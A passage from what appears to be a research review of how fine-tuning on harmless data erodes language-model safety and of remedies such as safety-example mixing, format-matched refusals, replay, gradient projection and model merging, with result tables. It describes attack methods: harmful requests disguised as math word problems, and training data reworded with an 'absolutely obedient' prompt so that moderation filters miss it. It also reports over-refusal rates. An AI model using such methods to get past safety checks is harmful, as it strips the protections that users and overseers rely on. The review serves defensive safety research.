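The size of the rebound fits this explanation. Llama 3 scored 8.07%, still below the original model's 10.50% and far below the 22.88% it reached after fine-tuning on GSM8K without safety data. The larger mixture therefore lost much of the safety that the corrections had added, but it still protected the model. Fang and colleagues don't report how many corrected examples each mixture contained. Keeping that number fixed while adding more of the model's ordinary answers would test the explanation directly.

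Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of safety data on GSM8K and also found that adding more could increase harm. With BeaverTails, the models became less safe as the share grew, as one would expect from a dataset with many bad answers. With Aegis, a small amount reduced the ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. These runs had no correction step, so a shortage of corrected examples can't be the reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to the limited range of risks in the selected examples. When examples are chosen by rank, a larger share also includes ones with lower scores.

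More safety data doesn't always cause this rebound. Pham and colleagues saw none with up to 1,000 of Bianchi's examples. Before raising the mixing ratio, a user should therefore check whether the additional examples are as good as the first ones. The user should also check for over-refusal, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests it generally rose as the models became safer.

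## Safety examples and the requests they do not resemble

Most of Bianchi's safety examples, like most requests in tests such as AdvBench and DirectHarm4, are short commands to help with something harmful. A good score on these tests after training on the examples therefore shows how a model handles requests much like those it was trained to refuse. Users phrase harmful requests in many other ways, and a model can also give bad advice when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

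### Harmful requests written as math problems

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's math problems for six passes and mixed in 2,483 of Bianchi's safety examples, used once each. The safety examples were about a quarter of the dataset but only about 5% of the examples used in training, because each math problem appeared six times.

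The researchers tested each model on DirectHarm4, their set of 400 direct requests for help with malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. They also had GPT-4 write 100 prompts that start like a GSM8K math problem and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for a party, then wants to write a post urging his friends to turn the party into a drunk-driving competition. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst of five scores.

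They also varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's message. The plain template only marks the message as a question. The Alpaca template adds a sentence about following an instruction. The third adds Meta's safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content.

| Template in training | Template in use | Plain requests, no safety examples | Plain requests, with safety examples | Math-style requests, no safety examples | Math-style requests, with safety examples |
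|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 11.0% | 0.3% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca | Alpaca | 46.4% | 1.3% | 41% | 13% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 15.8% | 2.5% | 38% | 12% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 1.8% | 0.8% | 5% | 4% |
| Alpaca | Safety prompt | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1% | 1% |

When the template stayed the same, the safety examples prevented nearly all harmful answers to plain requests, but the models still complied with 12% to 14% of the math-style requests, compared with at most 4% before fine-tuning. The subject of the requests can't explain the gap. All 100 math-style requests are variations on a single AdvBench request, for a post that encourages dangerous behavior, and the models trained with safety examples didn't fully comply with any request in AdvBench. They evidently refused the plain version but sometimes answered it at the end of a word problem.

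GSM8K trains the model to answer anything that looks like a word problem, so it pushes hardest toward compliance with requests in this format. The safety examples still carried over to some extent, since they cut the rate with the Alpaca template from 41% to 13%. But each result with safety examples comes from a single training run, so the differences between 12%, 13% and 14% are not meaningful, and 100 variations on one request can't give a general rate for disguised requests.

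### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

The last two rows of the table show the remedy Lyu and colleagues propose, "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". The developer fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt and adds one at deployment. This goes against the usual advice to keep training and deployment as similar as possible.

It helped to fine-tune without the safety prompt and add it only in use, even when the training data had no safety examples. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an attack success rate of 4.5% on DirectHarm4 with this method, compared with 27.0% when the prompt was present in both training and use. For Mistral-7B the rates were 19.0% and 48.0%. Mistral's rate with the prompt was 4.5% before fine-tuning, so the method still left considerable damage in a model whose safety training was weak.

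Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand why the method works. A simple explanation is that a model trained on math with the safety prompt sees thousands of examples of complying after reading the prompt, until the prompt no longer makes it cautious. Leaving the prompt out of training would keep the model from learning that association. Another of their tests supports this explanation, because models fine-tuned with Meta's safety prompt also became less safe when tested with differently worded safety prompts.

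Changing the template can reduce accuracy. The drop was modest for the Llama model trained with the plain template, which solved 33.4% of GSM8K's test problems with that template and 30.0% with the safety prompt, compared with 20.3% before fine-tuning. But the model trained with the Alpaca template fell from 33.1% to 21.8%, barely above its 20.6% before fine-tuning. The combination that almost eliminated harmful answers to math-style requests therefore lost nearly all of the improvement in math. A different safety prompt, with a reminder both before and after the user's message, did better with the plain template, with an ASR of 0.2% on DirectHarm4 and 31.3% of the math problems solved.

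The remedy also works only when the safety prompt is present. A company can add the prompt to every conversation in its own product, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, and the model then behaves as in the first rows of the table. This is a mild example of misbehavior returning under particular cues.

### Rewriting safety examples in the format of the task

In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) changed the safety examples instead of the prompt. They had first presented the idea as *Mimicking User Data*. Their method gives a language model four of the user's training examples and one of Bianchi's safety examples. The model then rewrites the safety example in the format and style of the user's data, keeping the content of the safe answer.

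If every refusal in the training data has one format and every task answer has another, the model can lower its loss on both by using format alone to decide when to refuse. A model that does this will answer harmful requests written in the task's format. Bianchi's models trained only on questions may have learned a similar shortcut. If the formats match, the model can distinguish the two kinds of examples only by the content of the request.

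Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on each of seven tasks with checkable answers. Training on the tasks in their usual format left the model's attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench at 0%. To create damage they could then try to repair, they reworded the data as an attacker might to get past a company's content filter. They turned questions into instructions with full-sentence answers, added a system prompt describing the assistant as absolutely obedient, or did both. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of any resulting dataset.

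The table shows the ASR on AdvBench after training on PIQA, a set of questions about how to do everyday physical tasks. In the runs with safety examples, those examples made up half of the training data.

| Format of the PIQA data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Rewritten safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obedient-assistant prompt | 8.3% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
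| Instructions | 64.4% | 42.9% | 0.2% |
| Instructions and obedient-assistant prompt | 79.8% | 77.1% | 0.2% |

Ordinary safety examples did little against the hardest version, and with the obedient-assistant prompt alone they tripled the attack success rate (ASR). The contrast in the data may have taught the model to refuse by default and obey whenever that prompt appeared. Rewritten examples usually brought the ASR below 5% when they made up only 1% of the data. Ordinary examples did not bring it below 40% on the hardest version at any share up to 50%. With GPT-3.5 and data that used the obedient-assistant prompt, a 10% share of ordinary examples lowered the ASR from 56.0% to 23.9%, and the same share of rewritten examples lowered it to zero.

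Format mattered less on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where ordinary safety examples reduced the attack success rate for the hardest version from 51.9% to 5.6%.

The rewritten examples also had drawbacks. Models trained with them tended to refuse more harmless XSTest prompts than models trained with ordinary safety examples, though fewer than the original model, which refused 78%. The rewritten examples also lowered accuracy on the two instruction versions of PIQA, from 75.7% to 63.9% and from 72.7% to 58.5%. The paper calls such losses typically negligible, which is fair for the other tasks but not for these. Ordinary safety examples lowered PIQA accuracy by about as much, so the loss probably comes from using safety examples for half of the data rather than from rewriting them.

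Eiras and colleagues present the reworded data as attacks, but a customer with no harmful intent could easily write a task as instructions with full-sentence answers. That change alone raised the attack success rate from 0% to 64.4%.

The reassuring result for the usual format also depends on the model and the learning rate. In the DataRx experiments, Zhang and colleagues found substantial damage to Mistral-7B at the same learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even before fine-tuning, though, Mistral answered 65.5% of DirectHarm4's requests harmfully. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the damage in all three models they tested but generally improved task accuracy, so a user who tunes only for accuracy could choose the more dangerous setting.

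Format also matters when nobody has manipulated the data. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions reworded to ask for either lists or poems. The ASR rose sharply on harmful requests that asked for the same kind of text as the training data, and it rose more when more of the training data had that style. Training on lists weakens refusals in general, as He and colleagues had found, and in this experiment it weakened them most for harmful requests that asked for lists.

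Safety examples in the same style as the training data protected the model best, and 50 of them were enough. In further tests on three models, Xiao and colleagues found that their style-matched examples preserved safety better than five other defenses, including the prompt-template method and Eiras and colleagues' rewriting. Researchers often find that their own method works best, but one of the other five defenses uses the same idea, which makes the idea more credible than the ranking.

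A company that runs a fine-tuning service can easily match the format of its safety examples to each customer's data, because it can see the data and rewrite the examples automatically. But Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write training data meant to confuse the rewriting model.

### Good advice carried into the wrong setting

A refusal, whatever its format, helps only when the model should refuse the request. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied ordinary requests for advice where the right answer depends on the setting. For example, keeping all the raw recordings from a wildlife survey is good scientific practice, but keeping all the background sound from people's homes invades their privacy.

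The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to write 1,000 training examples in each of three areas, along with 1,000 test questions from a setting where the same behavior would be wrong. The privacy training examples are recommendations to keep or share research data and open-source code, while the test questions concern data such as a mobile app's user records. For gender equality, the training examples are about choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions are about people. For physical safety, the training examples describe real risky behavior, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions are about human safety. A judge model checked the training examples, and the researchers removed the few it rated as misaligned.

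The researchers then fine-tuned four models. The judge that had checked the training examples also scored each test answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of answers that scored 70 or more before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
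| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

When asked whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds, the original Llama-3-8B recommended explicit consent. After training on research data, it recommended keeping the raw recordings because the noise can reveal when people are at home.

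General tests would have missed this effect, because the share of misaligned answers on three broader sets of questions never rose by more than about 4 percentage points. The effect may be smaller in practice, since the researchers wrote each of their own test questions to resemble a training question. When they reworded the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the training data, the rates of misaligned answers fell but stayed well above those of the original models.

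Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety-labeled questions and answers, to the fine-tuning data. In other runs they added Bianchi's 2,483 examples. For privacy, adding safety examples did not reliably reduce misaligned answers in any of the four models, even when there were four times as many safety examples as other training examples. In other areas it helped only modestly in a few cases, such as the Qwen models on gender equality.

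PKU-SafeRLHF may be a weak remedy because the answers it labels safe, like those in BeaverTails, aren't necessarily refusals. Better refusals probably wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the privacy questions don't ask for anything a model should refuse. The model has to answer them with different advice, and neither dataset was designed to teach when to keep data and when to delete it.

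A few examples from the affected setting worked much better. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write good answers to some of the test questions, added them to the training data, and tested the models on the remaining questions. Restoring the models' original rates took 50 such examples among 1,000 for privacy and 25 for gender equality. For physical safety, it took 50 for the Qwen models and only 10 for the Llama models, which had less damage to undo. These numbers are probably optimistic, since the added examples came from the same generated set as the test questions.

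Putting good answers from the affected setting in the prompt, without further training, also removed nearly all of the effect, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to consider the context helped much less. It lowered the privacy rates by up to 6 points and sometimes raised the rates in the other two areas.

Bakman and colleagues offer an explanation based on the models' hidden states. Before fine-tuning, the models had very similar hidden states for the training and test questions, and fine-tuning moved both in a similar direction. When the researchers added the average shift for training questions to the original model's hidden states, the model gave more misaligned answers to the test questions than when they added a random vector. They also fine-tuned models while pushing the hidden states for the training questions away from those for the test questions, which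 reduced misalignment in most settings. Those models learned the training answers less well, so weaker training may explain some of the reduction.

In the three areas, the directions that separated good answers from bad ones were almost unrelated. That would help explain why general safety data did so little. If bad behavior has no shared direction, training against one kind of harm won't necessarily affect another.

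The effect also appeared with real data. The researchers took 391 Dolly examples that ask the model to choose between options, for example which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these made models more likely to pick a group of people when asked which job applicants to avoid, and the effect was larger than with 391 random Dolly examples.

Commercial models have a similar weakness. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned five OpenAI models and Llama-3-8B on 3,000 office-assistant conversations. In one version, the assistant looks through the user's emails and files whenever they might help, while in the other it asks first. They tested the models on 493 scenarios where an assistant must decide what personal information to share. Accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to the original models after training on the first version and by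 less than 1.5% after the second.

Ordinary datasets did less damage, but some still did a lot. After training on conversations about emotional experiences, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same scenarios fell by 24% and GPT-4.1-mini's by 20%. Customer-support conversations lowered it by 17% and 19%. Training on GSM8K had almost no effect. Scores on AgentHarm, a test of openly malicious tasks for AI agents, changed by at most 2% after training on the emotional and customer-support data, so a developer who tests only refusals would miss the problem. Goel and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between helpfulness and restraint, while Bakman and colleagues suspect context confusion.

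The main difficulty with targeted examples is knowing which settings need them. Someone training a model on research data would have to guess that it might start giving bad advice about smart speakers. The guess is easier for a model with a single purpose, because the developer knows what kinds of questions users will ask.

### Clinician-checked data for medical advice

When a model is fine-tuned for medicine, the task data may themselves be unsafe. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses HealthCareMagic-100k, a collection of about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 27.7% of the doctors' answers as relatively safe. In one exchange, a patient with worsening pain and a swollen neck after dental work asks whether to fly the next day. The doctor sees no need to postpone the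 trip and prescribes an antibiotic and painkillers without examining the patient.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 answers to be more cautious while still addressing the patient's concern. Five licensed clinicians then reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten answers in three rounds and sent back any that were unsafe, inaccurate or unhelpful. The safety examples are mostly careful medical answers with advice on when to see a doctor, so they teach the model to answer carefully rather than refuse.

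The researchers combined these 25,000 examples with about 20,000 others that an automatic method selected. They trained two models on mixtures of this safety data and 50,000 unscreened exchanges, using the same number of training steps in every run. A GPT-4 judge scored the safety of the models' answers to 466 patient questions. In a related experiment, its ratings matched clinicians' ratings on 88.8% of a sample of answers. The medical score measures how well answers to other health questions meet criteria written by physicians.

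| Share of safety data | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B, medical score | Qwen3-8B, safe answers | Qwen3-8B, medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9% | 69.7% | 33.5% |
| 25% | 42.7% | 20.5% | 71.9% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3% | 78.5% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 20.1% | 82.6% | 33.2% |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8% | 86.3% | 33.0% |

Safety improved steadily as the share rose, and the medical score hardly changed. The 1- or 2-point differences in that score come from single training runs, so the apparent peak at 50% may be due to chance.

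Safety data made up a quarter of the medical mixture but improved safety by only 2 to 5 points, whereas a few percent of refusals can prevent most of the damage from harmless task data. The likely reason is that the two parts of the medical mixture contradict each other. The unscreened exchanges contain unsafe answers to the same kind of question that the safety data answer carefully, while math problems don't teach a model how to answer a harmful request. Cleaning the task data would address this conflict more directly than adding safety data to outweigh it.

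The study does not report the models' safety rates before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the mixtures preserved the models' safety, improved it or only limited the loss. It also does not compare medical safety examples with general ones. The evidence for using medical examples therefore comes partly from the privacy experiments, where specific examples worked and general ones failed.

Clinicians' time is expensive, so Shi and colleagues also looked for a way to add to the checked examples automatically. Their method trains a model on both the checked examples and a pool of unchecked ones, and learns a weight for each unchecked example. The weight falls when the model, guided by the checked data, assigns the example's answer a low probability. They applied the method to a pool of 25,000 examples, 5,000 of which were high-risk originals, and kept the 80% with the highest weights.

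Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 69.3% of patient questions after training on this selection, compared with 64.7% for the best rival method and 57.3% for the whole pool. Dropping a random 20% of the pool also raised the rate, to 62.9%, although random removal should leave the proportion of risky examples about the same. If that 5.6-point gain is mostly chance, the method's 4.6-point lead over its rival could be too.

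## Replay compared with other ways to prevent forgetting

Mixing safety examples into the task data is one of several remedies for catastrophic forgetting, and some of the others need no safety data during fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues tested six remedies, treating safety training as the first task in a sequence and the user's task as the second. They assumed that a company fine-tunes its own model for customers and still has the original safety data. When the task data was harmless, the methods that kept using a small sample of the safety data protected refusals best. Methods that use no safety data during fine-tuning have beaten ordinary mixing mainly when the task data contained harmful examples, and some have made fine-tuning on harmless data more damaging.

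### Matching scores, projecting gradients and anchoring weights

Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples together with the aligned model's output scores, the raw numbers it computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Fine-tuning then minimizes:

loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖current scores − stored scores‖²

Suppose the aligned model gives "Sorry" a score of 4 and "Sure" a score of 1 as the first word of an answer, which makes "Sorry" about 20 times as likely. If training on math changes these scores to 3 and 2.5, "Sorry" is only 1.6 times as likely, and DER's penalty for the two words is (3 − 4)² + (2.5 − 1)² = 3.25. A written refusal contains only the chosen word, whereas the stored scores also record how likely each alternative was. The penalty starts at zero because the model's scores still match the stored ones. DER therefore doesn't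 train the model toward new wording, which refusals from another source can do. However, it copies any mistakes in the aligned model's scores.

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) also stores safety examples but doesn't train on them directly. At each step it computes the gradient of the task loss, g, and the gradient of the loss on stored safety examples, s. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task would make the safety loss worse, so A-GEM changes the task gradient to:

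g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

For a model with only two weights, let g = (2, −3) and s = (1, 1). The dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of s is 2, and the formula gives:

g′ = (2, −3) + ½ (1, 1) = (2.5, −2.5)

The dot product of g′ and s is zero, so a small step against g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged. It still lowers the task loss almost as fast as a step against g would, since g′ · g is 12.5 and g · g is 13. Alssum and colleagues say this ensures that the loss on the stored examples doesn't increase, but that is exactly true only for infinitely small steps. When the dot product of g and s is positive, A-GEM doesn't change the task gradient, so the safety loss falls only as a side effect of learning the task.

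Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works on the weights. It penalizes changes to those that matter most for safety:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value in the aligned model, and Fᵢ (the Fisher information) estimates how sensitive the model's answers to the safety examples are to that weight. Moving a weight by 0.2 adds 100 times as much to the penalty if F = 10 as it does if F = 0.1. EWC needs safety data only to calculate F before fine-tuning. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can miss damage from several weights changing together.

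Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses no safety examples and keeps the model's last hidden states on the task data close to those of the aligned model. Refresh Learning replays written safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after task training, and uses the larger one.

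### Results on harmless task data

Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA for three passes on GSM8K math problems, movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or Python coding examples. For methods that use stored safety examples, they stored 5% as many as there were task examples. The table shows the score on each task and the average ASR, as judged by Llama Guard, on AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and the requests from Qi and colleagues.

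| Method | ASR after math | Math solved | ASR after reviews | Reviews correct | ASR after code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
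| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The three methods with stored safety examples kept the ASR below 2% on every task. It is hard to measure how much they reduced task performance. On a 500-problem math test, the plain fine-tuned model solved 124 problems, the DER model 110 and the A-GEM model 113. Each of these rates has a sampling error of nearly 2 percentage points, so the results are too imprecise to rank DER and A-GEM and only suggest that both models learned slightly less math than the plain one.

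EWC's penalty was apparently too weak for math and too strong for code. After fine-tuning on math, the model had almost the full task score but had lost most of its safety. After fine-tuning on code, it was fairly safe but solved fewer than half as many problems as the plain model.

This comparison leaves out the obvious baseline, ordinary mixing with written refusals. Refresh Learning is the closest to it because it replays written answers rather than scores, and its ASR was as low as DER's. Storing the scores may therefore add little when the data is harmless.

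The remedies may also be less necessary for other starting models. This model's safety training consisted of 10,000 supervised examples, and fine-tuning on math undid most of it. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's own Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same math problems with a plain template, its ASR on DirectHarm4 was 11.0%, though they used a different judge and stricter scoring.

### Small buffers and harmful task data

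In their remaining tests, Alssum and colleagues replaced one-tenth of the task examples with harmful requests and harmful answers from BeaverTails. These tests include ordinary mixing, but they measure resistance to harmful training as well as forgetting. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts each model refused, averaged over XSTest and two parts of OR-Bench.

| Method | ASR after math | ASR after reviews | ASR after code | Harmless prompts refused after math |
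|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary mixing | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | – |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

DER had a lower ASR than ordinary mixing on all three tasks, though only barely on the movie reviews. A-GEM lost its earlier advantage. Training on harmful examples directly opposes training on safety examples, and removing the part of each update that conflicts with the average safety gradient evidently leaves much of the harmful examples' effect in place.

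DER also needed few examples. After fine-tuning on math, its ASR was 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. Storing 50 examples therefore achieved about 98% of the reduction in ASR that storing 250 did, even though the training data contained ten times as many harmful examples. Math scores showed no trend, at 21.8%, 20.4% and 20.8%.

DER's lead over ordinary mixing may come from its stored scores, from repeating the safety examples more often, or from both. Three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of five take 3,000 steps. If DER draws five safety examples at every step, as replay methods commonly do, it uses each of 250 examples 60 times, or each of 50 examples 300 times. Ordinary mixing would use each example three times. Replaying written refusals as often as DER replays its examples would separate the two effects.

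Models trained with DER refused more harmless prompts than those trained with LwF, 14.4% against 3.0% after fine-tuning on math and 16.1% against 2.1% after fine-tuning on code. With Lisa, a method that alternates between task and safety data, the rates were 18.0% and 23.5%. The paper gives no rate for the model before fine-tuning, so DER may have only preserved an existing tendency to refuse. The paper also describes DER's stored examples as unsafe prompts with refusals. Half of the original safety data was harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. If the stored examples left these out, adding them back would be easy to try.

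LwF looks like the best compromise in this table, but its three ASRs are identical to those in the test with harmless data, which suggests a copying error. When the share of harmful data increased to 20%, LwF's ASR after fine-tuning on math rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. At 30%, DER's ASR was still 4.8%.

### Constraining changes to the weights

Users without the original safety data often do have two versions of the model's weights, from before and after post-training. *AsFT* uses the difference between them as an "alignment direction". It splits each change in the weights, ΔW, into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and penalizes the second:

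loss = task loss + λ × ‖part of ΔW at right angles to the alignment direction‖²

The reasoning is that training on harmful examples moves the weights almost at right angles to the alignment direction. The similarity was about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random changes. Both are close to zero, as expected for lists of millions of numbers, so this is weak evidence that the direction is special. The penalty may work largely by keeping the model near its original weights.

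In tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat on news classification, AsFT and ordinary mixing both gave 1.6% harmful answers when the fine-tuning data was clean. Plain fine-tuning gave 2.4%, so there was little damage to prevent. When one-tenth of the data was harmful, plain fine-tuning gave 17.6%, mixing 16.8% and AsFT 4.0%, with the same task accuracy for mixing and AsFT. Mixing hardly helped in that test, but it removed most of the damage in Alssum and colleagues' tests with contaminated data. The two studies used the same learning rate but different models, harmful examples and numbers of passes, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

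SafeLoRA also needs both versions of the weights, but it corrects the model after training by projecting LoRA's changes onto the difference between them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that its benefit depends on the model and on how one chooses among the trained versions. For the larger Llama on grade-school math, the most accurate SafeLoRA version solved 67.8% of problems, against 68.5% with ordinary LoRA, and gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time instead of 6.9%. The safest version solved only 49.7%. For the larger Qwen on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave harmful answers more often, 9.7% of the time instead of 5.7%. On Alssum and colleagues' contaminated movie reviews, the ASR with SafeLoRA was still 72.4%.

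Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, take an approach closer to A-GEM. They find that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, and that they can estimate the main one from a single example. Their method removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with those directions. They report that it recovers nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance.

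There is a theoretical reason to doubt that avoiding a fixed set of directions is enough. In Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, the task gradient starts out at right angles to the few directions that matter for safety. The gradient changes as the weights move, however, and the curvature of the task loss can bend the path toward those directions. Under their assumptions, early in training:

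- the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time;
- the safety loss grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴.

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16, so a method could look safe in a short test and fail in a longer one. The law can't hold for long, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness fall again after the second pass. The proof also concerns ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't show that a projection will fail if the method recalculates the safety gradient during training. A-GEM does recalculate it, and kept its ASR below 1% through 3,000 steps of harmless math training.

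### Constraining hidden states

Since the same refusals can survive many changes to the weights, another option is to protect the hidden states that produce them. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze the model and train small modules that edit its hidden states. Before training, they identify a few directions in the aligned model's hidden states that are associated with refusing. They then add a penalty:

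loss = task loss + λ × ‖P (edited state − original state)‖²

P keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the refusal directions, so the modules can change everything else freely. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmless math, medical or general-instruction data, its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 35% to 37% with LoRA and 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Task accuracy was about 2 points lower with RefusalGuard.

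LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, but Asif and Amiri also varied the penalty's weight, λ, while keeping the same kind of module. The ASR was 41% with no penalty, 12% at λ = 0.1, and 7% at λ = 0.5, the same as before fine-tuning. The task score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. The penalty itself therefore accounts for most of the protection. They compare RefusalGuard with other methods that act on hidden states but not with replay, and they don't test over-refusal, which matters for a method that holds refusal directions in place.

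### Merging with the original model

The cheapest alternative leaves training alone. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tune an aligned model as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

merged weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × fine-tuned weights

The user picks a, between 0 and 1, by testing the merged model on the task. This takes no safety data and no extra training. Farn and colleagues tested it on three model families and four harmless tasks (reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use), with three random seeds each. The merged models often had an ASR near the original model's and matched or exceeded the fine-tuned models' task performance. Merging also restored much of Llama-3-8B's ability to follow detailed formatting instructions, which fine-tuning had weakened, so it can repair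 losses that safety examples don't address.

MagMax keeps the larger change to each weight, while averaging shrinks the changes from fine-tuning on the task, so MagMax's weaker results are not evidence against averaging. Farn and colleagues compared merging only with two standard ways of limiting overfitting, not with replay, and did not test task data that contained harmful examples. The closest comparison with mixing comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that averaging weights during training led to a lower ASR on AdvBench than mixing in safety examples did.

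A related method adds a safety update to the weights instead of moving them back. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model further on human preference data, subtracted its earlier weights, and added the difference to a fine-tuned model. Adding the difference takes seconds, but producing it requires safety data. They measured the average share of harmful requests refused on seven tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, math training had lowered this share only slightly, from 80.3% to 77.5%, and the addition raised it to 96.7%. For Llama-3.2-3B, code training had lowered it from 78.1% to 13.6%, and the addition brought it back to only 68.0%. The first result is well above the original model's rate, so the addition did more than restore what the model had lost. The average doesn't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

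### Defenses that fail on harmless data

Many defenses come from research on attackers who train a model on harmful examples. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests several of these defenses on harmless medical and financial data, starting from a model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.5%.

| Method | ASR after medical data | ASR after financial data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14% | 81% |
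| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| Safety-anchored fine-tuning | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine was far worse than no defense. It disturbs the model's internal representations in the direction that most increases the training loss, to teach the model to withstand such disturbances. According to the paper, this direction points away from harmful behavior only if the training data include harmful examples, and can point toward harmful behavior if the data are harmless. SAP's adjustments are essentially arbitrary on harmless data because they rely on a detector that was trained on harmful examples and never activates on harmless ones. EWC barely helped with the financial data, and had also failed to protect refusals in Alssum and colleagues' math test.

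The method that worked partly resembles DER. It penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the aligned model, while searching for small disturbances that would make the differences larger. A second penalty limits changes to the hidden states in the layers that drift most. These figures show that some alternatives to replay fail where replay has usually worked. They don't include results for replay itself, so they don't show whether the new method improves on it.

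Seth and colleagues' results partly conflict with these. A defense they label "SafeGrad/Vaccine" raised Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate after legal training from 51.9% to 93.6%. Vaccine was originally meant for safety training before a user's fine-tuning, so the two studies may have adapted it differently. But Seth and colleagues also found that seven defenses, including AsFT, SAP and Lisa, barely improved on plain fine-tuning when applied to other model families. These were single runs, but the gap from AsFT's own results is large. A user considering any of these defenses should first compare it with plain fine-tuning on the same model and task data, because a defense that works against harmful training examples may not protect the model when the data are harmless.

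## Replay over three fine-tuning tasks in a row

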